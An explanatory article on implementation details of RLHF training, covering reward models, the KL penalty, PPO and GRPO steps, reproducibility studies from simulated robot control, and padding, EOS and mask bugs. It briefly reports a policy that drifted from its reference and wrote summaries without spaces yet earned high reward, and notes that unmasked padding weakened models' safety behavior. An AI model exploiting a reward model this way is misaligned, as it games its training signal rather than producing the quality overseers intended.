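# Implementation details that determine RLHF outcomes

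## How RLHF training works and what counts as an implementation detail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. It is first trained on very large amounts of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at answering questions helpfully. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to build a numerical score for answers, then trains the language model to increase that score.

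A few equations describe RLHF, but they leave many decisions to whoever implements it. Some of those decisions change how well training goes.

### Three stages

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system that summarizes Reddit posts. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of 116,722 human-written summaries.

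The second stage produces the reward model, which gives a response a single score. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and it learns from about 93,000 comparisons in which a person preferred one summary to another. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the person chose, $y_r$ the one the person rejected, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. Only the difference counts. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and the developer has to pick one. Huang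 and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The model being trained is now called the policy, and generating the responses is called the rollout. An algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in those that scored worse. Huang and colleagues ran this stage for a million responses.

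### The KL penalty

A reward model is trustworthy only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that chases the score will tend to leave that region. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore trained on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model), and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the same reason for the penalty,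 that it keeps the output close to the samples the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since their human raters judged only style.

The penalty does not always keep the policy close to the reference. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model, which had one billion parameters, the policy drifted far from the reference and still earned a higher total reward than in the other runs, even with the penalty included. It wrote sentences without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

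Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, they used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update to keep the divergence near a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations keep $\beta$ fixed instead. Its experiments used 0.05, or 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models, which, unlike smaller ones, benefited from a weaker penalty.

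### One reinforcement-learning step

The third stage repeats one step many times. A three-token response illustrates the step, with numbers taken from the explanation of the penalty in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The prompt is the single token "usually" and the response is ", he would".

The program first collects a batch of prompts. A batch is a rectangular array, so the program adds padding tokens to the left of shorter prompts, which puts the last real token of every prompt directly before the first generated token. The policy then generates a response to each prompt, and the reward model takes the prompt and response together and returns a score (0.4 in this example). Next, the policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of every response token. For each token, the program multiplies the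 difference between the two log-probabilities by $\beta$ (0.15 here) and subtracts the result from that token's reward. It adds the reward model's score only to the last token's reward.

| Token | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.0497 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.0064 |
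| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.3047 |

The policy now gives "would" a probability of 3.9%, against 2.1% under the reference model, so the penalty lowers its reward from 0.4 to 0.3047. The other two tokens are less likely than under the reference model and receive a small bonus. This can happen because the log-probability difference for a single sampled token is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

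The text of the Hugging Face post adds the penalty term to the score, whereas the equation in Ziegler and colleagues' paper subtracts it. Following the text literally would make the last token's reward 0.4953 and encourage the policy to drift from the reference model. A program with this mistake would run without an error message.

The reward then has to become an advantage, a measure of how much better a token did than expected. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of most early RLHF work, the expectation comes from a value model. This is a further network that predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come, and it trains alongside the policy by comparing its predictions with what the response actually earned. Generalized advantage estimation combines predictions and rewards:

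$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$R_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before that token (zero after the last one), $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at that token, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 in RLHF, so later rewards count in full. The setting $\lambda$, often 0.95, controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions of future reward. At 0, the advantage uses the reward at the current token and the value model's prediction for the rest of the response. At 1, it uses all the rewards through the end of the response instead of that prediction.

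If the value model predicts zero throughout, the three advantages are 0.331, 0.296 and 0.305, and the update makes all three tokens more likely. If it instead predicts 0.35 before each token, the advantages are 0.015, −0.037 and −0.045, and the update makes "he" and "would" less likely, even though the response and its score are the same.

PPO turns the advantages into an objective to maximize:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

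The symbol $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights, which training adjusts, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ denotes an average over tokens. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of token $y_t$ under the policy being updated ($\pi_\theta$) divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response ($\pi_{\text{old}}$). Both probabilities are conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens $y_{<t}$. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If the advantage of "would" is 0.305 and the update raises its log-probability from −3.2339 to −3.0339, the ratio reaches 1.22. This exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the objective becomes flat for this token and stops pushing its probability up. With a negative advantage, the objective becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

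Last, the program averages over the batch, which can be done in more than one way, and an optimizer updates the weights. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 responses before generating new ones. Lambert notes that many other runs take a single update per batch. In that case, the policy being updated is the same one that generated the responses, so the ratio is 1 and PPO's clipping has no effect.

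Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group supplies the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, std is the standard deviation, and every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. If one of four responses has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. Its standard form moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the penalty is no longer part of the advantage calculation.

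### Algorithm, hyperparameters and code

When people say that they "used PPO", they conflate three things. The first is the published algorithm, which includes the objective, the definition of the advantage and the order of the steps. The second is the hyperparameters, the numerical settings that a paper reports. Huang and colleagues list fourteen for their PPO stage, including $\beta$, $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$, the batch size and the learning rate. The third is the set of choices that a reader can find only in the code.

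One implementation detail in the GRPO formula is whether the standard deviation divides by $G$ or by $G-1$. The advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 come from dividing by $G$. Lambert's example code uses PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library whose standard-deviation function divides by $G-1$ by default, so the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5. OpenAI's 2019 code has other such details. It kept sampling to a fixed length even after the model produced its end-of-sequence token. It also gave each parallel process a different random seed for generation but, apparently by mistake, the same seed for shuffling the data.

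A paper and its code sometimes seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's summarization paper gives the spread of one layer's initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. They call this a typo. The paper may instead be giving the variance, since a variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, but readers can't tell from the paper alone which explanation is right.

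An implementation detail is a choice that must be made for the program to run, that the published description of the algorithm leaves open, and that can affect the trained model or its measured performance. The border with reported hyperparameters is not sharp, because whether a choice counts as a detail depends partly on who wrote the paper and how much they included. Ziegler and colleagues name the PPO code they built on and say that they used "default values for the other parameters". The clipping range is therefore formally a reported hyperparameter, but a reader has to open the right version of another project's code to find its value. Ziegler and colleagues also state that they switched off dropout (the random silencing of parts of a network during training) and explain how they handled the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. Other papers leave both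 choices to the code.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

The description so far assumes a reward model. Since late 2024, much reinforcement learning on language models has instead used a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the response. Lambert gives two examples. For a question about the sum of the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is 77. For a coding task, the program runs the model's function and checks its output against known results. The rest of the training step can stay the same, so the two kinds of work share software and often advice.

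Advice about the KL penalty does not always carry over between training against a reward model and training on problems with checkable answers. A reward model's scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, while a correct answer to a sum stays correct however the policy reaches it. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have dropped the penalty for this reason, and because their runs are longer and they want the policy to explore. An experiment showing that training on mathematics goes well without the penalty is weak evidence about training against a reward model, where summaries written without spaces can earn a high score.

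Checkers and reward models also produce different distributions of rewards. A checker often returns only 0 or 1, so all the responses in a GRPO group may earn the same reward, in which case every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Learned scores rarely tie exactly, but GRPO can magnify small differences between them. Four responses scoring 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42 get advantages from −1.41 to 1.41, even though the differences in their scores may be noise in the reward model.

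Response length also matters. Huang and colleagues capped their summaries at 53 tokens, whereas an answer from a reasoning model can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000. An error too small to notice in a single token can build up far more over such a long response, and the averaging method matters more when lengths vary so widely. Some systems mix the two kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training its R1 model. A measured effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reward produced it.

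Experiments on simulated robots come first, because researchers there ran into the problem of undocumented choices before anyone applied PPO to language models. The discussion of language models then follows the order of a training step: preparing the tokens, ending the response, computing the policy's log-probabilities, reconciling the generation software with the training software, averaging the loss, and updating the model. Once the program runs, its builder can check it against OpenAI's early results, then try to reproduce a full chat model, and only then compare algorithms.

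## What earlier experiments in simulated robot control found

OpenAI developed PPO on simulated robots and video games, two years before Ziegler and colleagues used it on language models. In the standard robot tasks, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a small neural network receives the positions and speeds of a robot's joints and outputs the forces to apply to them. The robot earns a reward at every step, largely for moving forward, and its return is the sum of those rewards over one attempt. The robots include Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Training one takes little enough computation to repeat dozens of times, so researchers could measure how much their results depended on the code.

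### Different code and different seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, compared three public implementations of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify. TRPO solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t[\rho_t A_t] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \le \delta$$

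where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $\delta$ limits how far one update may move the policy. This limits each step, whereas RLHF's KL penalty applies to the total drift. PPO replaces the limit with clipping, which is cheaper to compute.

With the same policy network (two layers of 64 units), five seeds and two million simulator steps, the three implementations gave these average returns, with standard errors:

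| TRPO implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

The OpenAI version scored highest on Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah. Anyone testing a new algorithm against TRPO on HalfCheetah could report a huge improvement or none, depending on which version of TRPO they had downloaded. Hidden code doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rllab version used a linear value model while the others used a neural network, and batch sizes also differed in at least one of the comparisons.

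Henderson and colleagues also trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. This is a false positive, since both groups came from the same setup. A well-calibrated test would produce a p-value that small about once in 600 splits, so either the split was unlucky or the test did not suit the data. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that the actual error rates of such tests differ from the stated rates when the data violate the tests' assumptions. Either way, an average over five seeds can mislead, and some of the papers that Henderson and colleagues surveyed had averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best two or three.

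Differences between codebases persist. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games with matched hyperparameters. Three beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, and the other two in less than 15%. The three stronger implementations still differed significantly from one another on nine games. For three of those games, the cause was a default in the game library, which capped episodes in two implementations but let them run longer in the third. Setting the same cap cut the third implementation's average score on Atlantis from about 2.1 million to 850,000. The differences on the other six games remained unexplained.

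The same team then repeated part of *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) with a different implementation of DDPG, another algorithm for robot control. Two of the three conclusions about the best hyperparameters changed. The recommended network was no better than a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale made no difference.

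### Nine choices in PPO's code

Comparing whole codebases can show that the code affects results, but not which part is responsible. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine features of OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions and that the matching TRPO code lacked.

| Choice | What the code does |
| --- | --- |
| Value clipping | Limits how far the value model's prediction can usefully move in one update |
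| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Initialization | Starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales the network's inputs to mean zero and variance one |
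| Observation clipping | Cuts the rescaled inputs off, usually at −10 and 10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any update whose overall gradient norm exceeds 0.5 |

Value clipping shows how much a line of code can hide. The PPO paper trains the value model on the squared error $(V - V_{\text{targ}})^2$, where $V_{\text{targ}}$ is the target for the prediction $V$. The code instead minimizes

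$$\max\big[(V - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ (\text{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon) - V_{\text{targ}})^2\big]$$

with the same $\varepsilon$ that limits the probability ratio. A ratio has no units, but a value prediction is in units of reward. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 is a tight limit if returns run into the thousands and a loose one if they stay below 1, so the effect of value clipping depends on whether the code also scales the rewards.

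Interactions like this make it risky to test choices one at a time. Engstrom and colleagues had the computing power to run a factorial ablation on the first four, switching each choice on or off in every combination to make 2⁴ = 16 versions of PPO. They trained each version on Walker2d and Humanoid with five seeds at each of several learning rates, and kept the learning rate with the best average. Without that search, a choice that changes the size of the updates could look harmful only because the old learning rate no longer suited it.

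This gives 80 agents per task, all of which provide evidence about all four choices. For example, the effect of reward scaling can be estimated by comparing the 40 agents that had it with the 40 that did not, because the other three choices are balanced across the two groups. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline would need only five versions, but each comparison would be between two groups of five agents, and its result would apply only when the other choices were at their baseline settings.

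Reward scaling, initialization and learning-rate annealing each had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest returns only with all three. Value clipping did not have a similarly large effect.

### Separating the algorithm from the extras

Many researchers credited PPO's advantage over TRPO to clipping. But the PPO code also had the nine extras, so Engstrom and colleagues trained the two missing combinations, PPO without the extras and TRPO with them. They also trained a version of PPO that kept the extras but dropped the clipping of the ratio. Each average below comes from at least 80 agents. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results.

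| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 [3,157–3,426] | 2,513 [2,391–2,632] | 806 [785–827] |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 [2,602–2,866] | 2,142 [2,008–2,279] | 674 [656–695] |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 [2,976–3,126] | 2,466 [2,381–2,549] | 1,030 [979–1,083] |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 [2,709–2,873] | 2,043 [1,948–2,136] | 586 [576–596] |
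| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 [2,701–3,024] | 2,371 [2,316–2,424] | 831 [798–869] |

A conventional comparison would be between the first row, PPO with the extras, and the fourth, TRPO without them. On Walker2d, PPO would win by 501 points, and a reader would credit the algorithm. PPO's lead shrinks to 242 points when both algorithms use the extras, and when neither does, TRPO is ahead by 56, which is well within the noise.

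Engstrom and colleagues condense the first four rows into two numbers per task. The average algorithmic improvement (AAI) is the larger of the two differences from changing the algorithm, ignoring sign. The average code-level improvement (ACLI) is the larger of the two differences from adding the extras. On Walker2d:

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|3292 - 3050|,\ |2735 - 2791|\} = 242$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|3292 - 2735|,\ |3050 - 2791|\} = 557$$

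On Hopper, the corresponding figures are 99 for the algorithm and 421 for the extras (423 if calculated from the rounded returns). On Humanoid, they are 224 and 444. The extras mattered more than the algorithm on all three tasks.

Despite their names, these measures are maxima, not averages, and they drop the sign, which hides which algorithm did better. True averages are stronger evidence that the extras matter more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from TRPO to PPO raises the average return by 93 on Walker2d and 73 on Hopper but lowers it by 68 on Humanoid, while adding the extras raises it by 408, 397 and 288. A single summary number also hides how the effect of the extras depends on the algorithm. On Humanoid, they add 132 to PPO's return but 444 to TRPO's.

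The most striking result of that interaction is on Humanoid, where TRPO with extras scored 1,030 and PPO scored 806. The comparison is not quite even, because PPO used its extras unchanged from OpenAI's code, whereas for TRPO the team searched over which extras to use and how to set them, and added a schedule for $\delta$. TRPO also used a $\lambda$ of 0.85 in its advantage estimates, against 0.95 for PPO. The result is therefore good evidence that TRPO was never as far behind as people believed, but weaker evidence that it is the better algorithm for Humanoid.

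Engstrom and colleagues conclude that PPO without clipping often matches standard PPO. It does on Humanoid, and on Hopper the intervals just overlap, but on Walker2d standard PPO is clearly ahead. The tuned policy learning rate for PPO without clipping was five to seven and a half times lower than for standard PPO, so smaller steps may have partly substituted for clipping.

Clipping restrains the policy less than one might expect from its formula. At the start of an update the ratio is 1 for every action, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping, and nothing in the objective limits its size. Once a ratio passes the limit, the objective is flat, so the gradient stops pushing the ratio further but doesn't bring it back. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded $1+\varepsilon$. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, but the extras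 changed how it developed, as well as how much reward PPO earned. Without them the divergence kept rising through training, whereas with them it peaked halfway and then fell.

### A larger search and a checklist

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues built one program with more than 50 implementation choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They couldn't test every combination, as is possible with four two-option choices, which have only sixteen. Picking every setting at random produced agents that barely learned, because one bad setting is enough to ruin a run. The team therefore sorted the choices into eight groups whose members seemed likely to interact, such as everything about network architecture. For each group, they drew its settings at random, also varied the learning rate, and kept everything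 else at values known to work.

To judge an option, they reported the 95th percentile score among all configurations that used it. This is roughly the score a developer would get by choosing that option, trying about 20 random settings of the other choices in its group, and keeping the best. The measure suits developers who intend to tune, but for those who don't, it overstates the value of an option that works only with careful tuning.

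Most surprisingly, making the initial weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the robot's first actions hardly depend on its observations, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Papers rarely mentioned this setting. Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the value model's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch (the portion of a batch used for one update) made little difference, and gradient clipping helped slightly.

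Two of Andrychowicz and colleagues' findings appear to conflict with those of Engstrom and colleagues. The first is that learning-rate annealing brought only small gains, apart from 15% on Ant. Different scoring may partly explain this, since Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over the whole of training, which gives less weight to late improvements, while Engstrom and colleagues looked at final rewards. The second is that PPO's clipped loss was the best of those tested on four of the five tasks, while plain policy gradient, which has neither clipping nor a probability ratio, did badly. However, plain policy gradient is a cruder method than PPO without clipping, and it performs poorly when it makes several passes over the same data.

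*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists everything a programmer must match to reproduce OpenAI's PPO, rather than ranking choices. It links each item to the relevant line of code. The list has 13 core details, nine for Atari games, nine for robot control, five for networks with memory and one for actions that have several parts. One item is a constant in the Adam optimizer that the PPO paper never mentions and that differs from the defaults of the common software libraries. The post's lead author, Shengyi Huang, later led the 2024 rebuild of OpenAI's summarization system.

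"OpenAI's PPO" could refer to several versions with different results. On the Atari game Breakout, the PPO paper reported a score of 275, while a 2018 version of the official code scored 114 and the last version scored 409. Huang's team chose the last version and copied it faithfully, including behavior they thought was wrong. For example, when an episode hits its time limit, the code counts future rewards as zero, although the game could have continued. Copying such flaws makes sense when the aim is reproduction, because a programmer who fixes them along the way can no longer tell the effects of deliberate changes from those of bugs.

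### What carries over to language models

Several of the most influential choices in robot control have no close counterpart in RLHF. The robots' policies were small networks that started from random weights, so the scale of the last layer determined their first actions. In RLHF, the policy starts as a language model that already writes fluently, and it keeps its last layer. The value model often gets a new output layer, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the scale of the value network's last layer mattered much less in robot control. Observation normalization has no equivalent either, because a language model's inputs are tokens, not physical measurements on different scales.

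In robot control, rewards also arrive at every step, and the code scales them using a running discounted sum, whereas an RLHF reward model scores only the finished response. Andrychowicz and colleagues call the discount factor one of the most important settings and suggest starting at 0.99, but RLHF usually leaves it at 1. They also found that special treatment of time limits made no difference, probably because their limit of 1,000 steps was generous. This finding may not apply to a language model whose response stops before it reaches an answer.

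Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested some of the inherited choices with a learned reward model and policies based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama model. They argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy than those of a robot learning from scratch. If so, techniques that reduce noise but add bias should be less useful. Their results fit this argument. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily at lower values, whereas 0.9 had worked well on all the robot tasks. Turning off both ratio clipping and value clipping did not meaningfully change learning. However, the loss was clipped less than 5% of the time, so clipping had little effect even when it was on. A run that makes more passes over each batch, or takes larger steps, could need it. The evidence on value clipping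 is more consistent, since neither the robot studies nor this one found a benefit.

The methods from these experiments transfer to language models better than the settings do. Any comparison of two language-model algorithms faces the problem that Engstrom and colleagues exposed, and the remedy is still to give both algorithms the same extras and tune both. A debugging check from the ICLR Blog Track post also applies unchanged. On the first minibatch after a rollout, every probability ratio should be exactly 1. Any other value means the program has failed to reproduce the probabilities it sampled with.

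Cheap repetition is the hardest part to transfer. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two setups when results vary across seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, each setup needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ give a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, measured a $\sigma$ of about five percentage points in small-budget language-model training with verifiable rewards. At that level a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per setup, a three-point gain 44, and a two-point gain nearly 100. The figure for $\sigma$ comes from one developer's runs, and it varied: one configuration had a third of the spread of another, which cuts the number of seeds ninefold. Still, few people can train a large language model even 16 times.

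Studies of individual choices in language-model training have therefore used simpler designs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares six choices one at a time, including the loss, loss averaging and advantage normalization. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) isolates normalization, clipping, masking and loss averaging. Both used verifiable rewards. Some of the differences are small, and small differences take the most seeds to confirm. The scaling study, for example, describes its preferred normalization as only "marginally better".

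Testing every combination of choices can take fewer runs than testing one choice at a time. With six on–off choices, testing a baseline and six variants with 16 seeds each takes 112 runs. A full factorial with one seed for each of the 64 combinations takes 64 runs, and it compares 32 runs with each choice on against 32 with it off. This advantage disappears if every combination needs its own learning-rate search. Engstrom and colleagues could run such searches because their networks were small, with 64 units per layer.

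## Preparing the tokens: padding, end-of-sequence tokens and masks

Padding tokens make a batch rectangular and should not affect the result. Every computation includes them by default, so the code has to exclude them each time.

### Padding side and positions

Prompts are padded on the left because generation continues from the last column of the array. With padding on the right, a short prompt would end in padding tokens, and the model would have to continue from those.

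Training uses text that already exists, so no column has this special role. Huang and colleagues pad their prompt-response pairs on the right for fine-tuning and for training the reward model. Right padding is safer when there is a choice. The model computes its output at each token from that token and the earlier ones, so padding at the end can't affect the real tokens, and their positions count up from zero as usual.

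After generation, the array can have padding on both sides. The batch below holds two prompts, "usually" and "she thought about it", with responses starting in column 4. The token IDs are GPT-2's.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row A** | pad | pad | pad | usually | , | he | would | EOS |
| Token number | 50257 | 50257 | 50257 | 23073 | 11 | 339 | 561 | 50256 |
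| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row B** | she | thought | about | it | . | EOS | pad | pad |
| Token number | 7091 | 1807 | 546 | 340 | 13 | 50256 | 50257 | 50257 |
| Attention mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Response mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

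The attention mask marks the tokens that the model may draw on when it computes its output. The response mask marks the tokens that count in the loss and in batch statistics. A token's position is the number of real tokens before it,

$$p_j = \sum_{k<j} m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the attention mask at column $k$. The padding number, 50257, lies just beyond GPT-2's vocabulary, so the code in Hugging Face's 2023 post replaces it with 0 before running the model. The attention mask hides the substitute.

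OpenAI's 2019 code put the padding between the prompt and the response. When two padding tokens separated "usually" from ", he would", the code assigned the positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The Hugging Face team moved the padding to the left, computed positions with the formula above, and got the same outputs at the real tokens to about four decimal places. The side of the padding doesn't matter if the masks and positions are correct.

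Without the correction, "usually" would have position 3 instead of 0. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so this would change every probability in the row. Many later models, including the Pythia models that Huang and colleagues trained, use only the distances between tokens. Shifting a whole row changes their probabilities only through rounding, but a gap in the middle of a row would still affect them. Correcting twice is also an error. Hugging Face's generation function already adjusts the positions, and according to a comment in the 2023 code, generation collapsed when the caller supplied them as well.

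Leaving out the attention mask is worse, because the model then treats padding as text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) fed controlled amounts of unmasked padding to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that even a handful of padding tokens changed their output and weakened their safety behavior. In a training run, this fault makes a response's probability depend on the length of the other prompts in its batch. A developer can check for it by computing the log-probabilities of one response without padding, then again with padding on each side. The values should agree up to rounding.

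Rounding differences between padding layouts can be very small. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model on right-padded rows but used it during reinforcement learning on rows with left-padded prompts. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average score on the human-written summaries differed by 0.0005 between the two layouts, while the standard deviation of that model's scores on the validation data was 1.9. Larger differences of opposite sign can cancel in an average, so a test should report the largest difference, but nothing suggests that the change in padding mattered.

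When a prompt is too long, Huang and colleagues' code drops the post's last paragraph, which in one example shortens the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Cutting at a fixed 512 tokens would remove the "TL;DR:" at the end of the prompt, which is the cue to start summarizing. They also put the space after the cue at the start of the summary, not at the end of the prompt, because a trailing space can lead to odd generations. GPT-style tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) normally attach a space to the word that follows it.

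### One token for both EOS and padding

GPT-2 has no padding token. Its developers packed documents end to end during pretraining, with an EOS token between them, so there were no gaps to fill. A common shortcut is to reuse the EOS token as padding.

Supervised fine-tuning code often finds padding by comparing each token's number with the padding number. Row B ends with a full stop, an EOS token and two padding tokens. If the EOS and padding tokens share a number, the code removes all three from the loss, so the model learns to write the full stop but not the EOS token after it. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often keeps writing without stopping. Its responses then run to the length limit during reinforcement learning. Many systems give a fixed penalty to a response with no EOS token, so good and bad summaries can end up with the same score.

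Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, and the models they trained with one learned to end their summaries. Using the same token ID for padding and EOS is harmless if the code builds its masks from the recorded length of each sequence. To check the mask, a developer can print one training example with its loss mask and confirm that the last token included in the loss is the EOS token. After fine-tuning, a high share of responses should end before the length limit. If almost none do, the mask is the first thing to inspect.

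### Reading the reward at the right token

A reward model of this kind outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the EOS token. Nothing trains the others to measure quality. Huang and colleagues print the outputs of a one-billion-parameter reward model for one summary, which ends like this:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
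| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In every reward model examined, the outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative. The summary's reward, read at the EOS token, is 0.65. A program that reads one position too early returns 0.24, which looks like an ordinary score, but training never tied it to human preferences. Reading two positions too early returns −1.83.

Such errors are easy to make. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and subtracts one from its index. If EOS and padding share a number, the first match is the EOS token, and subtracting one gives the position of the question mark. The search also has to start after the prompt. In row A of the batch above, the first padding token is in column 0, so the result is −1, which Python interprets as the last column. That column holds the EOS token, so the answer is right by luck. For a row with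 padding at both ends, the code would return the output at a padding token.

Scoring code can read the score at a different position as long as the reward model was trained on the same position. According to the 2023 post, OpenAI's later summarization code reads it at the token before EOS. The risk is in combining a reward model from one project with scoring code from another.

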